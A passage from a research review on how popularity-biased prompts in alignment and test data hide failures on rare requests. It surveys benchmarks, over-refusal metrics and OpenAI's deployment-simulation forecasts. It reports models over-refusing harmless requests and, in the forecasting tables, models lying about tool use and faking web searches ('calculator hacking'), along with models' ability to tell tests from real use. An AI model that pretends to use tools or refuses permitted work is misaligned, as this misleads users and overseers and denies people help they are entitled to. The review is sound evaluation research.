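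*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each example. The model must be likely to refuse every unsafe training prompt and unlikely to refuse every safe one. In early experiments with one safety dataset, the model generalised poorly, and the researchers switched to the larger BeaverTails dataset. This suggests that strict requirements on each example do not make up for having too few examples.

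### Asking people for different conversations

A more direct remedy is to ask people for the conversations that ordinary collection misses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models and rate the answers. Two conversations could be about anything, two were to be about something important to the participant or connected with their values, such as work, religion or family, and two were to be about something controversial in their community or country.

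The instructions changed what people discussed. Without guidance, people more often talked about popular culture, recipes and travel. When asked to talk about values, they more often discussed relationships, job searches and religion, and when asked to talk about something controversial, they more often discussed abortion, gender and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. A single sentence of guidance can therefore lead people to raise subjects they might not otherwise raise, without a model having to invent them.

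The type of conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7b ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 did the reverse. A developer who tested only unguided prompts could have chosen a model that people liked less on controversial subjects. However, Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and did not train separate models on each type of conversation, so their results do not show that training on controversial prompts improves an assistant.

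Controversial subjects are also not necessarily rare or private. Many people argue about abortion in public, for example, but few would tell a researcher that their partner hits them. PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, paid £9 an hour, whose conversations would go into a public dataset. Some of the rarest requests may also be hidden among the 30% of opening prompts that did not fit any of the 22 topics the researchers identified.

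### Varying the answers

Even when a dataset includes a rare request, people can express a preference only among the answers they see. Before building Community Alignment, the preference dataset from five countries mentioned earlier, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that preferences varied widely within every country (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Yet the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four included one that reflected traditional values.

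To fix this, the researchers had one model write all four answers together and instructed it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Answers written this way are negatively correlated, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test the effect on training, the researchers kept PRISM's prompts and changed only the answers. They used GPT-4o to pick the answer in each set that best fitted a particular value, then fine-tuned Llama models on those picks. The fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time when the answers were deliberately varied, but only about half the time when the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure how well the models learned to match its judgments about each value.

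This method widens the range of answers but not of prompts. The researchers took some of Community Alignment's prompts from a prepared list and asked participants to write others, to cover real uses better. If nobody had asked about a rare clotting disease, varying the answers would not add that question.

It could still help with rare requests already in a dataset. If a woman writes about a violent partner and all four answers are long articles on domestic abuse, nobody can choose a short reply that first asks whether she is safe right now. A reward model trained on those choices would learn which article people liked best.

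## Tests of finished models on rare requests

Few outsiders can train an assistant, but anyone who can use one can send it common and rare requests and compare the answers. If the answers to rare requests are worse, popularity-biased alignment data is one possible cause. Rare requests may also be harder, or the pretraining data may have contained little about their subjects. Graders may also have less information to check the answers against. Most of the tests below measure the gap, and a few help explain it.

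### Small communities on Reddit

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well models can predict what particular Reddit communities like, using 12,149 test items built from 6,919 subreddits. A typical item includes a profile of the subreddit, a post and about four comments on it. The four tasks are to choose the comment the community liked best, estimate how its votes divided, write a comment that suits the community, and identify the community from the votes.

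"Alignment" here means agreement with a community's votes. Popular comments can be wrong, so a model with a low score may still give the community's members good answers.

The 17 models picked the best-liked comment 30% to 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Their accuracy at identifying communities varied much more, from 29% for DeepSeek-R1 to 84% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when the researchers hid the votes, so it was probably recognising the subject matter rather than the community's preferences.

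Lin and Wei found that accuracy was high for subreddits with many subscribers and much lower for small ones. They link the drop to the amount of data available about each community. Pretraining text probably contains less from small subreddits, which could produce the pattern even if alignment data played no part. Models also did better when they received raw conversations from the community instead of a summary, which suggests that the models lacked information about it.

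Votes are also a less reliable basis for scoring models in small communities. Suppose 60% of a community's members prefer one comment to another. If 1,000 of them vote, the preferred comment will almost certainly win. If only five vote, it will win about 68% of the time, so a model that always picked the comment most members prefer would still be marked wrong about 32% of the time.

### Obscure facts and little-viewed questions

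Early tests of factual knowledge found that models were much less accurate on obscure subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages range from heavily read to almost unread. The best version of GPT-3 correctly answered about 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. A much smaller model with 6 billion parameters correctly answered about 15% of those 4,000, so larger models had improved mostly on popular subjects.

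Eight of the ten models in that study were OPT and GPT-Neo models, which had been pretrained but not turned into assistants. Their accuracy also tended to rise with popularity, although only weakly in the smallest ones. Because these models weren't trained on alignment prompts, pretraining alone can produce this gap for simple facts.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) looked at the popularity of questions instead of subjects. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They found no errors in 55% of its answers to the most-viewed tenth of questions, 46% of its answers to questions with average views and 42% of its answers to the least-viewed tenth.

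The study suggests that ChatGPT had seen more about the popular topics in training. ChatGPT also did worse on questions posted after its release (42% correct, against 53% for older ones), which fits that explanation. However, little-viewed questions may be more specialised or less clearly written, and the study did not measure difficulty. Popularity made almost no difference to whether an answer covered every part of the question. Answers to popular questions were padded more often (84%) than answers to unpopular ones (72%).

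Newer models are still less accurate about obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page, then checked them again with other Wikipedia pages as additional evidence. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims in English that the evidence supported.

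| Subject | Best known | Most obscure | Gap | Gap with additional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 24 points | 13 points |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 63% | 25 points | 14 points |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 14 points | 8 points |

Obscure subjects have shorter Wikipedia pages, so the checker can mark a true statement as unsupported because the page doesn't mention it. The additional pages raised scores for obscure rivers a little, but the gaps between famous and obscure subjects narrowed mainly because scores for famous subjects fell. More evidence can't make a true statement false, so the checker evidently makes mistakes of its own.

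River lengths avoid this problem because researchers can check them against a database. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the best-known rivers and 99 km for the most obscure, even though famous rivers tend to be longer. The gap is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain. It may be larger for even more obscure subjects, since Braslavski and colleagues left out those with very short Wikipedia pages.

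### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can answer a question about an obscure subject wrongly even if it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to where the fact appeared and asked it to supply the missing part. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, and the model had to get all four right. Two of the questions went in one direction, such as where a band first played, and two went in the other, such as which band first played there.

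The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the pages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro. The last two rows count only facts that the model had stored.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled when answering immediately | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Recalled when reasoning first | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

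Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the rare facts, and its difficulty was mostly in recalling them. Reasoning before answering recovered many of these facts and closed about two-fifths of the recall gap. The study also found that storage improved with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%.

Alignment could therefore matter more than the PopQA results seemed to suggest, because later training could affect how well a model uses what it has stored. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, fine-tuning on obscure facts had such an effect by encouraging a model to guess. But a fact may also be hard to recall because it appeared only once or twice in pretraining, always in similar words. Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after alignment, so their results can't distinguish between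 these explanations.

Some models respond to obscure subjects by saying less. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that it produces. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% on the least popular of three groups of subjects to 39% on the most popular, but its precision barely changed, from 76% to 79%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was lower and varied more, from 51% on the least popular group to 63% on the most popular. A short, accurate answer would be safer for a patient with a rare disease than a long one full of errors, although it might leave out information she needs.

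*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), traces such failures to every stage of a model's development. Rare facts have little influence on the parameters during pretraining, and frequent facts can overwrite rare ones. Tokenizers, which divide text into the pieces a model reads, split unusual names into many fragments. Alignment can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, partly because reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common cases. Many systems also discard unlikely words while generating an answer, which can exclude the correct name. The survey supports each mechanism with earlier work but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

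### How much search tools help

Many assistants can now look things up. In the PopQA study, retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever did better than GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects, retrieved passages sometimes led large models to give wrong answers to questions they got right without retrieval, so the researchers suggested using retrieval only for unpopular subjects.

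*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes obscure subjects in its test of web search because models often have too little stored knowledge of them. Even with retrieval, systems can still do worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), two systems that answer questions about pictures using retrieved text got 74% and 71% right for subjects with over 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, and 41% and 40% for those with fewer than 100. In a manual review of 1,200 errors, 26% occurred because the subject was missing from the collection the system searched. In another 12%, the information was there but the system failed to find it.

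Live web search covers far more than a fixed collection, so it should less often lack the needed information. It may still fail to retrieve that information because of the blind spots that Taghavi and colleagues found in retrievers.

A model given the right information still has to apply it. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify the rare disease in about 60% of patients, although the prompt included the relevant signs. For the question about the contraceptive pill, a search could find a paper on the clotting disease, but the model would have to connect it to the hormones in that particular pill.

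For well-documented subjects, the remaining gap looks moderate. Without search, it was 8 to 14 points for GPT-5 with the additional evidence and 12.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning. These figures cover only factual knowledge, and they come from different tests than PopQA, so they aren't an exact measure of progress since 2022.

### Constructed dilemmas

Researchers can also avoid the bias of popular prompts by designing requests from scratch. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The final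 collection has more than 410,000 requests.

The researchers gave about 300,000 varied requests to 12 leading models of the time. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 220,000 of the requests, at least two models differed significantly, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, so the researchers could also check five OpenAI models against it. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table counts an answer as a failure if the judges found that it broke the specification or that its compliance was unclear.

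| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The exact rates depend on the judges, and any two judges reached the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang, and the model declined. One judge approved of the refusal because it protected a serious text, while another objected that the family was entitled to have the account rewritten.

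None of these percentages is a failure rate for rare requests. The requests are unusual, but nobody measured how often real users make similar ones, and the researchers designed them to be difficult. The language models that wrote the requests also refused to write some of the most sensitive ones.

Zhang and colleagues blame many of the failures on the specification, which contains rules that conflict or leave room for interpretation. If they are right, adding more prompts of this kind to the alignment data will not help until the developer decides what a good answer is. One request came from someone in a dangerous situation who wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. That difference would matter to a person with a violent partner, but the judges rated all the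 answers as equally compliant.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Over-refusal tests use requests that are unusual in a different way, because they resemble harmful ones but are harmless. XSTest, an early test of this kind, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the results into one error rate:

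(250/450) × share of harmless prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts fully answered

A model that refused everything would have an error rate of 56%, and one that answered everything would have an error rate of 44%. Without the harmful prompts, the model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

*RefusalBench* (2026) shows why a refusal rate alone is misleading. It tested recent models on biological research prompts and compared them by Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. For refusals it amounts to

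J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Suppose half the prompts are harmful. A model that refuses 60% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts has a J of 0. A model that refuses 55% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.5, although it refuses half as often overall. Among the models tested, Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 and refused roughly half as often. More refusals therefore don't necessarily make a model safer, and some current models distinguish poorly between legitimate and dangerous biology.

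Alignment data is only one possible cause of over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology. They attribute its refusals on biology mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic had added to block dangerous content, so changing the alignment prompts might not have prevented this one. Several large models also refused to write code that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, although smaller versions of the models treated the request as harmless. The researchers suspect that additional safety training had made the larger models too cautious. That would be a fault in alignment, similar to the one Bianchi and colleagues produced by adding too many refusals.

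### Less represented languages

A common question can also be rare because of its language. Badhe and colleagues describe earlier findings that models are more likely to produce unsafe content and are worse at following instructions in languages with little training text. Models also do worse when people write Indian languages in Latin letters, even when the models seem to understand the message. These languages are scarce in both pretraining and alignment data, so comparing finished models can't show which shortage causes these problems.

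Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, partly separated the effects of alignment from those of pretraining by testing models before and after alignment. They studied four assistants, built from the pretrained models Llama 2 and Mistral, in nine languages. On a multiple-choice reading test, alignment significantly improved results in most languages and significantly worsened them in none, although the developers had mainly meant to build English assistants.

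On a second test, models had to find the answer to a question in a short passage. Two of the assistants, Starling and Zephyr, were built from Mistral. Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Pretraining can't explain the difference because they shared it. Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning data was 99.9% English. Starling's developers did not release all of their data, but much of it came from the same sources as the data for another assistant, Tülu, whose data was about 13% non-English.

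This is some of the best evidence that the coverage of alignment data affects behaviour on less common requests. It isn't conclusive, because the two datasets also had different answers and the developers used different preference training. Most of the non-English examples in Tülu's data came from ShareGPT, so conversations that users chose to share can improve at least the coverage of languages other than English.

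All four assistants got worse at the passage test in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none.

### Whether reward models fail on rare prompts

Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, and Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, asserts that reward models fail systematically on rare inputs. Liu attributes these failures to groups of neurons, or circuits, that specialise in rare cases and get too little training. Liu proposes finding these circuits, estimating which are unreliable and training them on additional examples.

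It is a position paper with no experiments, and its main support is a mathematical bound:

error on rare inputs ≤ error on common inputs + C √(k log(1/δ)) / √N + β D

k is the number of circuits that specialise in rare inputs, N is the number of rare training examples, and D measures how differently the circuits for rare and common inputs behave. C and β are constants, and δ is normally the chance that such a bound fails. Quadrupling the number of rare examples would halve the middle term.

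Liu concludes from an upper bound that the error on rare inputs increases with the number of specialised circuits. But the actual error could stay small while the bound rises. Liu also states the bound without deriving it, and it is still a hypothesis that reward models contain such circuits.

Existing direct measurements don't sort prompts by rarity. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on new prompts written by people, instead of reusing prompts from other tests. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts may be harder, as the researchers intended, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

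Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model used to train the assistant Starling favored the United States. On 554 r/AskReddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. Yet Starling did not seem to pick up the bias. A fault in a reward model doesn't always reach the assistant, so a study of rare prompts would have to test both.

Such a study could take pairs of answers to real requests, sort them by how common the request is, and check how often the reward model agrees with experts about which answer is better. It should also record how often the experts agree with one another. If doctors disagree about the contraceptive pill question, a reward model that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

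### Separating rarity from difficulty and pretraining

A test can control for difficulty by changing only the subject of a question. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) generated 15,000 questions by filling templates with names from Wikidata. The same reasoning about why a person would not need a visa to attend an event, for example, can apply to a famous politician and an unknown one. The paper also describes an earlier dataset, CoLoTa, which replaced the popular subjects in existing questions with obscure ones. If a model does worse after such a swap, harder reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. The obscure name is still rarer in pretraining, though, so this design doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

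Testing a model before and after alignment helps with that. One can subtract the change on common requests from the change on rare ones:

(rare after − rare before) − (common after − common before)

A negative result means alignment helped common requests more. Ryan and colleagues made this kind of comparison with recorded conversations in which American, Nigerian and Indian speakers of English played a word-guessing game. The model had to work out the secret word. Before alignment, Mistral was right about 8% of the time for each of the three groups. The table shows how much accuracy rose after supervised fine-tuning on two datasets.

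| Speakers | Zephyr's fine-tuning data | Starling's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| American | +29.3 points | +36.3 points |
| Nigerian | +20.3 points | +27.9 points |
| Indian | +15.2 points | +20.3 points |

Alignment helped every group, but some more than others. For Indian speakers and Zephyr's data, the formula gives 15.2 − 29.3, or −14.1 points. Across the models in the study, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before alignment to as much as 17.1 points after it. Someone who tested only the finished models would have seen this gap but not the improvement for every group.

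Alignment may have revealed part of this gap instead of creating it. A model that gets only 8% right can barely do the task, perhaps because it doesn't follow the instructions, so its weaker grasp of Indian English would hardly show. Putting worked examples in the prompt can help by showing a pretrained model what to do. The PopQA researchers gave most of their models 15 examples.

Alignment also changes prompts, answers and feedback together, so a before-and-after test can't single out the prompts, as the training experiment proposed earlier could.

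A tester without access to training could still rule out some explanations for a model's bad advice about the contraceptive pill to a patient with a rare clotting disease. The tester could ask the same question about a common clotting disease, then have the model complete a medical text on the rare one. If the model does both correctly, the form of the question and missing knowledge are unlikely causes. The model may have failed to recall the fact when the patient asked, as Gemini 3 Pro often did with rare facts, or alignment may have taught it the wrong way to respond.

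## How well a biased sample predicts failures in deployment

A developer about to release a model needs to know how often it will fail once people use it, and that depends on what they ask. If f(x) is the model's failure rate on requests of type x, its overall failure rate in real use is

Σ p(x) f(x)

and its failure rate on a test set is

Σ q(x) f(x)

As before, p is each type's share of real use and q is its share of the dataset. The failure rates in real use and in the dataset are equal if p and q are equal for every type, or if the model fails equally often on every type.

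Suppose a model fails on 2% of common requests and 20% of rare ones. Rare requests make up 20% of real use but only 5% of a test set taken from popular forum questions. The failure rate is 2.9% on the test set and 5.6% in real use. Now suppose a new version fails on only 1% of common requests but on 25% of rare ones. Its failure rate falls to 2.2% on the test set but rises to 5.8% in real use. A developer who relied on the test would release the new version even though it fails more often in real use.

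### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by testing new models on a random sample of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
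2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have a grading model check each answer against every category. The share of answers that fall into a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

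The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others cover deceptive behaviour, such as inventing facts. One covers asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, but none covers refusing harmless requests or giving honest but mistaken advice. Bad advice about the contraceptive pill would therefore count only if it also fitted one of these categories, for example if the model presented a guess as certain.

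Testing with real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's existing safety tests are also a biased sample of real conversations, because they use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of the relevant challenging prompts, about 400 times the rate in real answers (0.038%). The tests underestimated extremism. None of the four models failed on the challenging prompts for it, but all of them produced some extremist content in real use. Multiplying the test results by a fixed factor would therefore not give the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5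 System Card* (2026) notes that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average use.

The challenging prompts might still indicate whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where their score was always zero and so could not show a change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

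Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 answers, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because some categories are a hundred times more common than others. Even using last year's rates as the forecast would give a high correlation.

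The researchers therefore also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It did better when rates changed a lot, including in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

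| Failures per 100,000 answers | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Yet the same method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

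The last three rows are the categories closest to personal crises, and in all three GPT-5.2's old rate was a better predictor than the simulation. Chance could explain the small differences for delusions and self-harm, because a rate of 5 per 100,000 is only about ten cases in the 200,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.2. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference for emotional reliance, which the simulation underestimated by a factor of three.

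### Changed prompts and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people start asking different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulated rate on old prompts ÷ simulated rate on new prompts) × (simulated rate on new prompts ÷ actual rate)

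The first ratio measures the effect of changing the prompts, since everything else is the same. The second measures the effect of the test environment, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had matched deployment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected that difference.

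Tool use is harder to reproduce, because web pages and files change after a conversation ends. For coding tasks, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses, then asked a second model to judge which of two sessions was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulating model had the original session, the code and examples of past tool responses. OpenAI has continued to use such simulations, including one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

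The small effect of changing the prompts is only weak evidence about popularity bias, because the old and new prompts came from the same product, a few months apart, and had passed the same filters. A comparison between ChatGPT conversations and popular forum questions could give a very different result.

### Conversations missing from both forecast and outcome

The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats (ChatGPT conversations that aren't kept in the user's history), business accounts, conversations held through other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone with a violent partner has good reason to use a temporary chat, so the sample may miss those conversations. It would also miss a patient who attaches her blood results.

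OpenAI applied the same exclusions when it measured the real rates after release, so a forecast can match the outcome perfectly and still be wrong for all users. Suppose a failure occurs in 4 of every 100,000 answers in the conversations OpenAI can study. Suppose also that temporary chats and opted-out users account for 10% of answers and that the failure is five times as common there. The true rate is then

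0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 per 100,000

or 40% higher than both the forecast and the measured outcome. These numbers are invented, and failures may be no more common in the excluded conversations. The validation cannot settle the matter. It resembles the usual test of recommender systems, in which developers check predictions against ratings that people also chose to give.

Removing personal details may also distort the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that this step may cause the graders to count some accurate statements as fabricated. The company calls the whole method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

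### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to publication. To test how well this works, Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat prompts and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with the rates OpenAI had measured in real use. This comparison comes closest to directly measuring how much a biased sample of prompts distorts an estimate of failures.

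The estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. For 95% of the estimates, the real rate was within a factor of about 11. If the estimate from WildChat is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a very common failure from a very rare one, but not to show whether a new model has made a failure twice as common.

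Williams and colleagues ran the same comparison for three of the five models and found an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat, against 1.75 times with recent ChatGPT conversations. The models and categories were the same, so the source of the prompts probably explains most of the difference. But the sources differ in more than whether users volunteered. WildChat was also two to three years out of date, and its users lacked many of the tools that ChatGPT now offers.

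Sheahan and Carroll report higher average errors than the paper for misaligned behaviour, as opposed to forbidden content. Their average is 3.6 times, compared with 2.5 in the paper, or 4.0 compared with 3.1 if the grader could not read the model's reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll say their numbers may vary slightly because they added more models. If the three shared models had the same errors in both analyses and every model counted equally, the two extra models must have had an average error of more than 5 times. That is a large difference for two models from the same company, so WildChat's accuracy may depend considerably on the model.

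They also report that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The six categories are among the eight in the misalignment group, and an error measured as a ratio can't be smaller than 1. If their errors were 37 times those of the other categories, the group's average would be at least 28, far above 3.6. The 37 probably comes from a different calculation, perhaps one in which a few extreme cases dominate. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, since WildChat consists mostly of short conversations that offer few occasions for a model to lie about a tool.

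Biased prompts may be better for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail. In a separate test, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. They could compare the results for 11 of the models with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97), although the prompts had little in common. Both tests may mainly measure how good a model is in general.

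Rankings for particular kinds of failure were much less reliable. Within a category, the correlation between the WildChat ranking of OpenAI's models and their actual ranking averaged 0.57. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer worried about one kind of sensitive request would need the ranking for that category.

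### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even an unbiased sample can miss a rare failure. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much.

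*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of rare failures in deployment from a smaller test. A model's answers vary, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A test in which every answer was safe can still help estimate the risk, because some prompts may have had higher elicitation probabilities than others.

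These small chances add up. If a deployment includes n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. But most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues estimate extreme quantiles, such as the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

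To do this they convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The score that 1 prompt in n exceeds is then roughly

c + d ln n

The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

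Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and the worst one has a probability of 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −4 to −3, so it shrinks to three-quarters of its size with each tenfold increase in rarity. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Logarithm of p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
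|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These misses were still small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny.

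For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

### When the test prompts come from a different population

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did in these experiments, because a Claude model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instruction and the researchers split them at random. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

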